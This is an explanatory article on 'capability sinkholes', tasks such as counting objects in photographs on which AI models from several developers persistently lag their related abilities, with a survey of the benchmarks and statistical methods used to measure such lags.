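# Capability sinkholes: tasks on which AI systems lag behind their own related abilities

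## What a capability sinkhole is

A capability sinkhole is a task on which successive artificial intelligence (AI) models from several developers stay weak while their closely related abilities improve. Most of these models are large language models, such as OpenAI's GPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude, which are programs that learn from huge collections of text and pictures and answer in text.

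Counting the objects in a photograph is a leading candidate for a capability sinkhole. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, produced new results on decades-old open problems in geometry, coding theory, group theory and other fields, according to Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026). In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) gave five models 68 unsolved problems that the mathematician Paul Erdős had posed or studied. Astra settled two of them (3%), and the other four models settled none. In *PhysCount*, Lu, Lv and colleagues (2026) showed Astra photographs of scenes with mirrors and panes of glass. For each scene they posed a set of about seven counting questions, such as how many cats are visible (reflections included), how many actual cats there are, and how many appear both directly and in a mirror. Astra got every question right in 3.38% of the 651 question sets.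 Five people who took the same test averaged 95.98%.

The two scores are almost equal, but nobody had solved any of the 68 problems when the researchers chose them, while careful people answer nearly all of the cat questions correctly. The comparison is rough, because Astra had software tools and up to 72 hours for each attempt at the Erdős problems but returned one whole number per question on the photographs. One wrong answer also fails a whole set in PhysCount, so the 3.38% score makes Astra's counting look worse than it is. Its counting was still poor. When it had to count everything visible, it missed by about three objects on average, on questions whose average answer was about eleven.

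Both tests are benchmarks, meaning fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare models. The five people's average score is a human baseline, meaning the score of a stated group of people on the same tasks.

### The three conditions

A task counts as a sinkhole only if models do worse on it than their results on related tasks would suggest. This lag must also persist over several model generations, meaning major releases in a developer's series, and appear in models from rival companies. None of these criteria has a fixed threshold. Two releases are too few to establish persistence, but beyond that some judgement is needed.

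"Capability sinkhole" is not an established technical term. Researchers mostly write about blind spots or jaggedness, which is the unevenness of a model's abilities compared with the usual human pattern of strengths and weaknesses. In *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026) propose a numerical index of jaggedness and treat a model as smooth if its strengths and weaknesses match those of people, regardless of its overall level. Jaggedness describes a model's whole profile of abilities at one moment, whereas a sinkhole is a single low point in that profile that must persist and also appear in competitors' models.

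Many low scores are not signs of a capability sinkhole. Four of the five models scored zero on the Erdős problems, but mathematicians had not solved them either, and a task that is hard for everyone shows no lag. (Epoch AI's web page for the benchmark, *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), reports that people and AI systems had together solved 17 of the 68 by late October 2026.) A low score on a benchmark that is new to developers is also weak evidence, because the next release may score much higher. For example, Morris and colleagues report that Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 41% on the visual puzzles of ARC-AGI-1, well below a human average of 64.2%, while its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 75%.

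Some failures are specific to one model or one small family. In PhysCount, Google's two smallest Gemma 4 models miscounted visible objects by 38 and 20 on average, while none of the other 38 models missed by much more than eight. Other failures are only occasional. In *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), the five best models get 96% to 98% of elementary tasks right on a single try but don't do so every time. This unreliability matters a great deal to users, but a model that usually succeeds at a task has the ability to do it.

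### Two difficult cases

Whether counting is a sinkhole depends on the specific task, such as whether there are few objects to count or many. There is strong evidence that models from different developers share the weakness. Lu and colleagues tested 40 models from OpenAI, Google, Alibaba, Meta, DeepSeek, Mistral and others, and the best, Gemini 3.7 Flash, completed 13.36% of the question sets. No Claude model took that test, but *Give the Model a Finger* (2026) reports results for Claude Sonnet 5 on ordinary photographs. The model gave the exact number for 74% to 82% of pictures with two to ten objects, depending on the set-up, but for only 21% to 25% of pictures with eight to eighty.

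Persistence is harder to establish. PhysCount dates from October 2026 and allows only short comparisons over time. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 3.84% of the sets and the newer GPT-6 Astra completed 3.38%, a difference of three sets in 651. The record is longer for counting in general. *CountVideoBench* (2026) traces the weakness back to CLIP, an older model that matches pictures with captions but failed to match them with "a photo of N objects" even when N was small. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, February 2026) still listed counting objects in an image among the simple-looking tasks that leading systems struggle with. These are different tests of different systems, so they support a lasting lag in the broad task of counting from images but provide little evidence about mirrors in particular.

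Results also depend on elicitation, which means the prompts, settings, tools and effort used to draw out what a model can do. When Lu and colleagues gave Qwen3.8-27B all the questions about a scene together, instead of one at a time, its share of fully correct sets rose from 7.37% to 23.96%. *From Seeing to Reporting* (2026) tested GPT-6.1 on 50 artificial scenes crowded with shapes. The model listed every object correctly in 20 scenes, but then stated wrong totals in 19 of them. A few lines of code would have produced the right totals from its lists. In those 19 scenes, the model found the objects but failed to add them up, so "counting" covers at least two skills, and a claim about a sinkhole should specify which one is weak.

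Mathematics is a different kind of difficult case, because the lag has gone. Morris and colleagues recount that GPT-3, a 2020 model, did well on complex language tasks but could not do simple arithmetic reliably. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, recalls that maths "used to be strangely hard" for language models and that people gloated about it. In November 2026 the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, as Williams (2026) reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*. It might well have been right to call mathematics a sinkhole around 2020, but the label needs dates and does not mean that the gap is permanent.

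### Related according to whom

Saying that a task lags *related* abilities assumes some way of grouping abilities, and the only existing groupings are human ones. Morris and colleagues call jaggedness "inherently anthropocentric" for this reason. They describe three possible groupings. Psychologists' lists of cognitive abilities, such as reasoning and memory, are conveniently short, with about ten to twenty headings. Lists of practical skills, such as writing or coding, are easier for users to interpret but can run to about 14,000 entries. Grouping by deployed impact follows what people do with the models, and it changes whenever the economy does.

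Whether a task counts as a capability sinkhole depends on which abilities are considered related to it. If counting and theorem-proving are grouped under the same subject, as they are in school, Astra's record looks absurd. A psychologist would classify counting cats in a photograph as visual perception and compare it with other visual tasks. PhysCount allows such a comparison, since all the questions in a set concern the same photograph and the same kind of object. Astra's average relative error was about 25% when it counted everything visible and 48% on questions that require matching a cat with its reflection.

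Lu and colleagues conclude that models are better at seeing the appearances than at working out which ones belong to the same object. Relative error makes this conclusion look somewhat stronger than it is, because the matching questions have smaller answers, so an error of one object counts for more. Measured in number of objects, Astra's error was actually lower on the matching questions (1.9 against 3.0). More persuasive evidence comes from the sets in which Astra got the visible total exactly right, where its combined accuracy on the remaining questions was about 52%, against 99% for people. There is therefore still a lag under the stricter map, but in a different place from where the school timetable would put it.

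### Earlier names for the pattern

The observation is older than language models. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec noted that high-level reasoning takes little computation compared with low-level perception, so a machine can be superhuman at some tasks and struggle with others that seem basic. This is now called Moravec's paradox, and it implies that perception will be harder for machines than reasoning.

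The word "jagged" comes from *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, a 2023 field experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues on how AI affects knowledge workers' productivity and the quality of their output. According to Morris and colleagues, the experiment found that the line between tasks AI can and cannot automate does not follow how difficult people think the tasks are. The frontier is jagged because two tasks that seem similarly difficult can fall on opposite sides of it. Unlike Moravec's paradox, this gives no general rule for which side a task will be on, so workers have to find out by trying. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy later used the term "jagged intelligence" in public comments, which Kelly and colleagues date to July 2024, and "jagged" has since appeared in official documents such as the *International AI Safety Report*. The idea of a sinkhole adds the requirement that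 a weakness last, which none of these three ideas includes.

### How a model gets its abilities

How developers build a model helps explain why a gap might last. A language model is a network of adjustable numbers with a fixed design, called its architecture. The architecture determines how the network splits its input into pieces, called tokens, and how many steps it computes for each token of output. In pre-training, the first and largest stage, the network learns to predict the next token in enormous amounts of data. Wrong predictions repeatedly lead to small adjustments of the numbers.

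Bhatia (2026), in *How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI’s Abilities*, reproduced this process on a small scale. He wrote out a million solutions to the 15 puzzle, in which a player slides numbered tiles into order, as sentences in a language with a 17-symbol vocabulary, and trained a small network of the same kind as ChatGPT's to continue them. The network solved 99.9% of 3,000 new scrambled boards. But when given a board one move from completion, it played a few moves and then tried an impossible one. It also failed on a board that was already finished. It strongly favored its first wrong moves, giving them a probability above 97%. The training examples came from randomly scrambled boards, and only about one in three million such boards is within 20 moves of being solved. One small network cannot satisfy the conditions of persistence and sharing, but it shows how a lag can arise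 on the easiest version of a task.

Bengio and colleagues note that gains increasingly come from stages after pre-training. One of these is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which the model attempts a problem, a program checks the answer, and training makes the kinds of attempt that passed more likely. This suits tasks whose answers a computer can check, such as software that must pass tests or a proof in Lean, a language for writing mathematics that a machine can verify step by step. Models also learn to write out a chain of thought, which is intermediate reasoning that comes before the answer. The architecture allows only a limited number of steps per token, so writing more tokens gives the model more computation to work with. Bengio and colleagues report particularly large gains from this in mathematics, software engineering and science.

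A harness is the software around a model that feeds it inputs, stores its notes, manages its memory and carries out its actions. For the Erdős problems, Epoch AI gave the model a command line, a text editor, a persistent memory, a to-do list, an offline library of 476,000 mathematics papers and the ability to delegate work to copies of itself, with a budget of $300 per problem. A test score always reflects the combination of a model, its harness and its elicitation.

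There are three main explanations for a lasting gap. The test may be at fault, for instance because its scoring rule turns small slips into total failure or its questions are put in a way that hides what the model can do. Training data and rewards may be thin. *CountVideoBench* attributes CLIP's trouble with number to captioned pictures that supply essentially no supervision for it. Or the architecture or the learning method may be limited, including its inductive bias, which is what a learner tends to conclude from limited examples. Experts disagree about this on a larger scale. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), says some expect that scaling up language models will be enough to reach general human-level ability, while others think a fundamental change of approach is necessary. If the test is at fault, a better test should make the gap vanish with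 no change to the model. If data or rewards are thin, training on the task should close the gap, and the skill should carry over to held-out variants, which are changed versions of the task kept out of training. A gap that reopens on those variants, however much training the model has had, would point to the architecture or the learning method.

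## How researchers measure a lag across models

A low score is a lag only in comparison with something else, and researchers use different comparisons. Morris and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, compare a model with people. The research organization Epoch AI compares a model's score on one benchmark with its scores on others. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026), in *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power*, rate how much of each ability a task demands and use the ratings to predict whether a model will succeed. The choice matters because a weakness that all models share is obvious in a comparison with people but barely shows in a comparison between benchmarks.

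### Comparison with people

A score of 41% may be dreadful on one test and excellent on another. Morris and colleagues therefore convert each score into a z-score, which is the number of standard deviations between the model and the human average. (The standard deviation measures how widely people's own scores spread around their average.) If x is the model's score, μ the human average and σ the human standard deviation, then

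z = (x − μ) / σ

They then clip the result to a range, such as −3 to 3, so that anything above 3 counts as 3 and anything below −3 counts as −3. Without a limit, one result far above human level could outweigh all the others, and a task that no human can do could give an infinite value.

The list of a model's z-scores, one for each task, is its jaggedness profile. The jaggedness index J is the standard deviation of the z-scores in that list:

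J = √( Σ(zᵢ − z̄)² / N )

Here N is the number of tasks and z̄ is the model's average z-score. J is 0 both for a model that beats people by two standard deviations on every task and for one that trails them by two.

Morris and colleagues work through an example with two tasks. On the 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a school competition with 15 questions, the human average is 6.24 and the standard deviation is 3.5. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 13.20, so its z-score is 6.96 / 3.5 = 1.99. On the visual puzzles of ARC-AGI-1, the model scored 23.2 percentage points below the human average, and the standard deviation is 22.8, so its z-score is −1.02. The two z-scores average 0.49, and each is about 1.50 from that average, so J is 1.50. Gemini 3 Pro's z-scores are 2.29 and 0.47, and its J is 0.91. By this measure Gemini 3 Pro is smoother than Gemini 2.5 Pro, mostly because it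 caught up on the puzzles.

Two tasks can only illustrate the method. J is then half the difference between the two z-scores, and it depends heavily on which people supply the baseline. Morris and colleagues describe the mathematics baseline as an expert average and the puzzle baseline only as a human average. If they had used ordinary adults for both, Gemini 2.5 Pro's z-score in mathematics would probably have hit the limit of 3, and J would have been about 2.

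The AIME also has a ceiling. Gemini 3 Pro was less than one question short of full marks, so it had almost no room to pull further ahead in mathematics, which helped to lower J. A model with full marks on both tests would still look uneven, with z-scores of 2.50 and 1.57 and a J of 0.47.

J does not show which skill lags, or even whether any does. A model that matches people on three tasks and trails them by three standard deviations on a fourth has a J of 1.30, and so does a model that matches people on three tasks and beats them by three standard deviations on the fourth. Finding a sinkhole therefore requires the model's profile of scores across tasks.

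The profile also works poorly for tasks that nearly everyone can do. If people average 96% on a counting test, with a standard deviation of 4 points, every score below 84% counts as −3, so a model could improve from 5% to 80% without changing its profile. Researchers therefore need to show the raw scores next to the z-scores. But the human average does not change when models do, so a comparison with people can reveal a weakness even if every model has it.

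### Comparison with other benchmarks

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is a general-capability score, meaning one number that summarizes a model's results on many benchmarks. Epoch AI calculates it from 41 of them. The method comes from item response theory, which examiners developed to compare students who had sat different exams. Each model has a capability C, and each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope α. The model's expected score is

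1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

As a model's capability increases, its expected score on a benchmark rises along a logistic curve, shaped like a stretched S. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope determines how quickly the expected score rises around that point. Capability has no natural unit, so Epoch AI sets the scale by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

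Epoch AI illustrates the slope with ARC-AGI and the machine-learning test WeirdML, two benchmarks of equal difficulty (145.4). A model with a capability score of 140 should score 39% on WeirdML and 25% on ARC-AGI. A model at 150 should score 59% on WeirdML and 72% on ARC-AGI. A model needs about 35 more capability points to rise from 20% to 80% on WeirdML, but about 13 to do so on ARC-AGI.

A computer searches for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that together best reproduce the known scores. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) introduced this framework with 1,324 scores for 179 models and 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. The missing scores do not matter much as long as enough models have scores on overlapping sets of benchmarks.

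A lag then appears as a residual, the difference between a model's actual score and the score its curve predicts. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repair, and worse than predicted on GeoBench, which involves pictures. Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench. They call this weak evidence that Anthropic and Google optimize for different things. Epoch AI also publishes separate indices for some subjects. A model that scores 160 in mathematics and 155 overall does as well in mathematics as a typical model with an overall score of 160, but is weaker elsewhere. Because Epoch AI scales every subject index to the same level as the general one, comparing them can reveal that one model is weak in mathematics, but not that all models are.

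A single number summarizes a model's abilities fairly well because models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others. Epoch AI measured this with rank correlations, which are 1 when two benchmarks put the models in the same order and 0 when the orders are unrelated. The median correlation was 0.73 across all pairs of benchmarks, 0.79 for pairs on the same kind of subject, and 0.68 for pairs on different kinds. Release dates inflate these figures, since a model from 2019 does worse than one from 2025 at almost everything. A rank correlation also ignores the level of the scores. If models scored between 1% and 5% on a counting test, in the same order as on every other test, the correlation would be perfect even though every model was bad at counting.

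Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* uses principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sums of benchmark scores that best account for the differences between models. One component captured about half of the variance, and all the benchmarks listed for it had positive weights, between 0.19 and 0.30. It measures something like being good at everything, which could come from one deep ability or from developers working separately on many abilities.

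A much weaker component was only borderline significant when compared with random data of the same shape. It gave positive weights to tasks in which a model operates a computer over many steps, and negative weights to video questions, a visual physics test and the hardest tier of the FrontierMath problems. It is called "Claudiness" because several Claude models were at one end of it and GPT-5 was at the other. If the component is not noise, it reflects a real unevenness in ability, but not a sinkhole, because it separates one developer's models from its rivals'.

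None of these statistics reveals a failure that all the models share. Suppose models with capabilities of 140, 150 and 160 all score 2% on a test of counting. A fit with a slope of 0.1 and a difficulty of 189 predicts scores of about 1%, 2% and 5%. No residual is larger than about three percentage points, so no model seems to lag, and the test just looks very difficult. Yet if people score 96% on it, every model is 94 points behind them. On GPT-6 Astra's scores alone, the fit would treat the PhysCount photographs and the unsolved Erdős problems as about equally difficult.

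A fitted curve can hide a plateau in the same way. If scores stay at around 20% while capability climbs from 130 to 160, a curve with a very shallow slope of 0.01 and a difficulty of 284 will match them almost exactly. An unusually shallow slope is therefore a hint that models are not improving at something, though a benchmark that mixes very easy and very hard questions can also produce one. Ho and colleagues think their method overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks. Hardly any model does well on these, so most of the scores lie on the flat bottom of the curve and give little information about where it will rise.

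The ADeLe Team, which developed Zhou and colleagues' method, makes the same objection to principal component analysis and related techniques. If most models of a generation lack an ability, that ability explains none of the differences between them, so the analysis will not find it. The team has a rival method to promote, but the objection is sound, because a test on which every model has the same score has no variance to explain.

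Researchers can use these methods to show that related abilities improved, and by how much. But to show that every model lags on a task, they need a standard from outside the set of models, such as a human baseline.

### Rating the abilities that tasks demand

ADeLe ("annotated demand levels") has 18 scales. Eleven are for general abilities such as logical reasoning, attention and understanding other minds, and five are for fields of knowledge. The other two cover how unusual a question is and how long it takes, which make it harder without requiring more ability. The scales run from 0, for no demand, to 5 or more, and a written rubric describes each level with examples. In a 2025 preprint, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues mention a classic puzzle in which Anne moves Sally's marble while Sally is away, and the question is where Sally will look for it. This might rate 4 for understanding other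 minds and 0 for quantitative reasoning.

Zhou and colleagues had GPT-4o apply the rubrics to 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks. Five people also rated a sample and reached a consensus. GPT-4o's ratings were close to that consensus, with agreement averaging 0.86 on an index where 0.7 usually counts as good.

Researchers then run a model on the questions and plot its success rate against the level of demand, one scale at a time. Each plot includes only questions on which no other demand is higher than the one being plotted, so that researchers don't mistake a failure caused by hard logic for a lack of chemistry knowledge. The success rate normally falls along an S-shaped curve, and the model's ability on that scale is the level at which it succeeds half the time.

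Ability in this sense does not depend on how many hard questions the test contains. Meta's Llama-3.1-405B answered 62% of the relevant natural science questions correctly and had an ability of 4.3. Zhou and colleagues point out that if the 699 hardest questions appeared 500 times each, the model's average score would fall below 40%. Its ability would still be 4.3, because repeating questions does not change the success rate at any level of difficulty.

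The ratings can also explain results that seem to conflict. A small reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distilled-Qwen-14B, scored 90.5% on GSM8K and 13.3% on OlymMATH Hard, although both are described as tests of mathematical reasoning. Its abilities in quantitative, logical and inductive reasoning were between 4.2 and 4.5. A typical GSM8K question requires levels of 2, 1 and 0 on these scales, respectively, while a typical OlymMATH Hard question requires about 4 or even 5 on some of them. The same model did slightly worse on the science test GPQA (59.1%) than on OlymMATH Easy (61.8%), even though GPQA requires less reasoning, because GPQA also requires scientific knowledge. Someone who took GPQA for a pure test of reasoning would have wrongly attributed the lower score to weaker reasoning.

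This kind of misdiagnosis is probably common. Zhou and colleagues checked whether each of 20 benchmarks covered a wide range of demands on the abilities it was supposed to measure and made few demands on others. None met both criteria. MedCalcBench, a test of medical calculation, mainly measured whether a model could find the right details in the text it was given.

To test the ratings, Zhou and colleagues trained a predictor for each of 15 models to estimate the model's chance of answering a question correctly from the question's ratings alone. They scored the predictors by AUROC, the probability that a question the model gets right receives a higher estimate than one it gets wrong. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1. The predictors averaged 0.84 on new questions from familiar tasks, 0.81 on new tasks and 0.75 on new benchmarks. A language model trained to predict success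 from the question's text did as well on familiar tasks, but its score fell to 0.79 on new tasks, and on new benchmarks it dropped much more than the score of the ratings-based predictors.

Microsoft advertises that *ADeLe* predicts how models such as GPT-4o will perform on new tasks with about 88% accuracy. That seems to misread GPT-4o's AUROC of 0.88, which was for familiar tasks and is not a percentage of correct predictions. The ADeLe Team reports an AUROC of 0.85 for GPT-4o on unfamiliar tasks, which is still good.

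A sinkhole could show up in ADeLe as a low ability on one scale and high abilities on the rest. This would be visible even if all models shared it, because a model's measured ability does not depend on how other models do. A sinkhole could also show up as a task that all models fail even though it rates low on every scale, which would mean the task demands something the scales leave out. According to the preprint, there is no ground truth for the levels. Experts wrote the rubrics, so whether an ability of 3 in spatial reasoning lags behind a 4.5 in logic depends partly on how they worded the levels.

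The *Nature* paper of April 2026 is the latest full account of the method, and it still uses version 1.0 of the scales. This version covers only text, so it cannot rate a task that uses a photograph of cats in front of a mirror. It also has few good questions at level 5 or above. The strongest of the 15 models in the paper, OpenAI's o1, was well behind the frontier by late 2026. The ADeLe Team has asked other researchers to help build newer versions.

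### False and exaggerated lags

All three methods depend on the test questions, and many benchmark builders choose questions because models fail them. Humanity's Last Exam, a 2,500-question test of specialist knowledge, excludes every question that a model answered correctly during testing, according to Neuroscience News' *Humanity’s Last Exam*. Scores at its release were therefore low partly because of how the questions were selected. As an extreme case, suppose a model has an 80% chance of answering each of 1,000 questions correctly, and its errors are purely random. If the builder keeps only the 200 or so questions it missed, the model has a score of zero on the new benchmark, but it would score about 80% on a second attempt. Real errors are less random, so the score usually rises less.

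Filtering a benchmark can produce the pattern that defines a sinkhole, with low scores for models and high scores for people. *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases* (2020) describes AFLite, an algorithm that removes questions whose answers simple classifiers can predict reliably. In the paper's experiments, the best models' scores dropped on every benchmark after filtering, while human performance remained high. The paper interprets this as a sign that the original scores were inflated. That may well be right, since models often exploit superficial cues, but the new scores measure performance only on the questions that remained after filtering.

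Scores and rankings also depend on which model filters the questions. *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (2021) found that filtering with stronger models lowered every model's score further and changed their ranking. On one test of whether a sentence follows from another, all the models then scored between about 35% and 45%. *Which population does a benchmark ranking describe?* (2026) calls it circular to score models on questions that their own answers helped to select. It also cites a comparison of models descended from Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen. The two families nearly tied on two benchmarks, but sorting the questions by two features that predicted which family would do better produced gaps of six to eleven points in favor of either family.

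Researchers can also introduce bias after the test if they search a table of results for the lowest score. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) analyzes the opposite case, in which the model at the top of a leaderboard tends to have been lucky as well as good, even if the test is clean and every model takes it once. Similarly, the lowest score tends to be unlucky. If a model were equally good at 40 tasks and each score had a random error of about three points, its lowest score would be about six points too low on average. To correct for this, researchers can treat the lowest score as only a hint of a lag and measure the task again with new questions. Public attention may have a similar effect, as Epoch AI suspects that benchmarks on which top models do badly attract more notice.

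Researchers can also misjudge a lag by treating percentage points as equal units of progress across benchmarks. On Epoch AI's curves, a model whose capability score rises from 145 to 150 gains 10 percentage points on WeirdML and 24 on ARC-AGI. Comparing the raw gains would suggest that WeirdML was lagging, although both follow from the same increase in capability. The scoring rule matters just as much. Kelly and colleagues distinguish between solving a task at least once in several attempts and solving it every time. A model with a 90% chance on each attempt succeeds at least once in four attempts 99.99% of the time, but succeeds in all four only 66% of the time. If researchers score one skill by the first rule and another by the second, they can create a gap of about 34 percentage points between two equally reliable skills.

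Contamination, the presence of test questions or close copies of them in the training data, usually exaggerates lags. It raises scores on old, popular tests, so a related skill measured with a new test looks weak by comparison. Zhou and colleagues found that the questions from the SAT, a US college admission test, were of a very familiar type, and they attribute GPT-4o's 98.3% on them partly to contamination. Contamination of the test for the weak task can instead hide a lag. Epoch AI adds that developers can optimize for particular benchmarks, and sees some evidence that makers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, do so more aggressively. Comparisons across developers can therefore be misleading even when the test questions haven't leaked.

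Finally, the human baseline may be poor or missing. *HumanVQA* (2026) reports an audit of 101 benchmarks for models that process images. Only 49 had a human baseline, and of those, just one gave a time limit for participants and just one gave their screen resolution. People who glance at a small picture for five seconds will miss things they would find in a minute, so such omissions can make a model's lag look smaller or larger than it is. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological capabilities, asks for the number of participants, their qualifications, how the testers recruited them and what resources they could use. These requirements would be sensible for a counting test too.

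Small samples are a particular problem for z-scores. PhysCount's five participants did so much better than the models that a gap clearly exists, but five people are too few to show reliably how much human scores vary. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the true standard deviation could be nearly three times the sample's, or only about 60% of it, and the z-score would change accordingly.

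### When to call a gap persistent

Researchers are less likely to mistake ordinary gaps for sinkholes if they have a definite rule for when a gap is persistent. One reasonable rule has two conditions. Models from at least three developers must trail people by 20 percentage points or more in three successive releases. Over those releases, the models must also close less than a quarter of that gap while closing more than half of their gap with people on related tasks. The exact numbers are arbitrary. Researchers should choose the task, the related tasks, the scoring rule and the human baseline before they look at the latest scores, and they should test the latest models on new questions.

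The table below contains invented percentage scores for three successive releases from each of three developers. Reading charts is the related task.

| Task | People | Developer A | Developer B | Developer C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading charts | 92 | 40, 66, 85 | 35, 60, 82 | 45, 70, 88 |
| Counting objects | 96 | 20, 24, 27 | 18, 25, 26 | 22, 23, 30 |
| Rotating shapes | 90 | 15, 22, 71 | 12, 20, 65 | 18, 30, 74 |
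| Judging distances | 94 | 30, 58, 80 | 28, 31, 33 | 34, 61, 83 |
| Naming rare beetles | 12 | 3, 5, 6 | 2, 4, 4 | 3, 3, 7 |

Counting objects meets the rule. Developer A's models began 76 points behind people and ended 69 points behind, closing only 9% of the gap. The other two developers' models closed 10% and 11%. On charts, all three developers' models closed more than 80% of the gap.

Performance on rotating shapes looked just as bad after two releases, when the developers had closed between 9% and 17% of the gap, but by the third release they had closed at least two thirds of it. Only Developer B has a problem with judging distances, and its rivals' success suggests that B could fix it. Scores for naming rare beetles are the lowest in the table, but most people cannot name them either.

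Even the counting result needs one more check, because a score in percentage points can hide progress. Suppose most of the pictures in the test contain more than twenty objects. Models could then go from counting five objects to counting fifteen with little change in their scores. A tester can check for this by sorting the pictures by number of objects and noting, for each release, the number at which the model is right half the time. If that number has stayed at about five, the models have stopped improving at counting, but if it has tripled, they have improved a great deal and the test was too hard to show it.

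## Where leading models lagged in late 2026

In late 2026, the most common weakness among leading models was reading pictures, especially counting objects and judging where things are. Models were also inconsistent on easy questions, and AI agents (models that carry out a task over many steps) were far better at some kinds of research work than at others. Most of these gaps don't meet all three conditions for a sinkhole, usually because the tests are too new to show whether the gaps persist. Counting comes closest to meeting all three.

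### Easy questions, asked repeatedly

Humanity's First Exam, which Kelly and colleagues at Google published on November 24, 2026, is the newest broad test of tasks that people find easy. One question shows coffee mugs and asks how many of those in front have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the color of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

Kelly and colleagues started from model failures that people had posted on X and Reddit. They listed 23 narrow skills, 20 of which are in the final exam, and wrote new questions for each. A question qualified only if it tested a single skill, was easy to explain, needed no expertise and would make a leading model's failure look absurd. Five models available in May and June 2026 also answered each question four times, and at least one of them had to fail it.

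This last filter can still let questions into the exam that models nearly always get right. If each of the five models had a 97% chance of answering a question correctly each time, the question would still have a 46% chance of producing at least one error in 20 answers.

Each question belongs to a family of four, made up of the original and three variants that change the wording, objects or layout but not the logic. There are 136 families and 544 questions. Pass@1 is the share of questions that a model answers correctly on a single attempt. Pass@4 requires only one correct answer in four attempts. Family pass^4 requires 16 correct answers, from four attempts at each of the four questions in a family (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*).

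The models answered every question six times, without web search or code. The usual way to estimate a four-attempt score from six answers is to count how many of the 15 possible groups of four contain no errors. If one of the six answers is wrong, five groups contain no errors, so a family with that single mistake would earn a third of the credit.

The five best of the 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single attempt but averaged only 85.8% on family pass^4. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did best, with 97.8% on single attempts and 92.4% on family pass^4. On the latter measure, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon scored 80.5%, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 73.7%, and the weakest model scored 18.6%.

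For the leaders, these drops are smaller than they would be if errors were independent. A family requires 16 correct answers, so with independent errors Astra would pass 0.978^16 of the families, or 70%. It actually passed 92.4%, which is what independent errors would give if a family required only three or four correct answers. For single-attempt scores between 96% and 98%, independence predicts family scores between 52% and 72%. All five leaders did better than that, so their errors must cluster. Astra is reliable on most families and unreliable on a few, which could be due to specific weaknesses or to ambiguous questions.

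Clustering also affects how often agents fail multi-step tasks. If errors cluster, a model that repeats similar steps will fail fewer tasks than it would if errors were independent, and the failures will be concentrated in tasks that involve its weak spots. Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, repeats a common warning that a model with 96% to 98% accuracy can still fail most multi-step tasks, because small error rates compound. At 97% accuracy per step, a model would fail more than half of 23-step tasks, but this calculation assumes that errors are independent and that the model never notices a mistake.

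The leading models probably do not trail people on this exam. Faisal reports that four people tried each original question, at least three of them got it right, and their average accuracy was 90.8%. Astra's single-attempt score is seven points higher, although it also covers the variants. The human figure is for single attempts, so comparing it with the family scores would be unfair. The exam was less than two weeks old in early December, too new to show whether any gap on it would persist.

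Mistakes in visual perception made up 73% of wrong answers on the exam. According to Rojas, 31% of wrong answers came from misjudging a position, direction or path in an image, and 23% from miscounting objects. Only 58% of the questions include a picture, so the error rate on those was at least about double the rate on text questions. Extra reasoning before answering also helped far less with pictures than with text and symbols.

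Even so, the best models can read simple pictures. If Astra makes the same mix of errors as other models, it misread the image in only about 3% of the questions that included one. The slightly older GPT-6 Astra did far worse on PhysCount's crowded and reflective scenes.

### Pictures and space

To find out whether a weakness persists, researchers need to put the same questions to several generations of models. *Blind-Spots-Bench* (Santelmo, Wei and colleagues, 2026) does this with questions from a class assignment. In October 2025, students on a graduate AI course at EPFL, a Swiss university, each proposed five questions that looked easy for people but that leading chatbots had failed. Santelmo and colleagues removed duplicates, questions that were too hard for people and questions that models solved easily. Of the 235 questions left, 108 use only text, 43 are about a picture and 84 ask the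 model to draw one.

The table shows the percentage of correct answers, averaged over four attempts, for some of the 32 models that answered in text. The models worked at medium effort and without tools.

| Model | Text questions | Picture questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 70.6 | 37.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 70.6 | 50.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 78.9 | 58.1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 84.0 | 58.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4 | 36.0 |
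| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 83.3 | 66.9 |
| Qwen3.5-122B (open-weight) | 63.9 | 48.8 |
| GLM-5.2 (open-weight, text only) | 73.8 | – |

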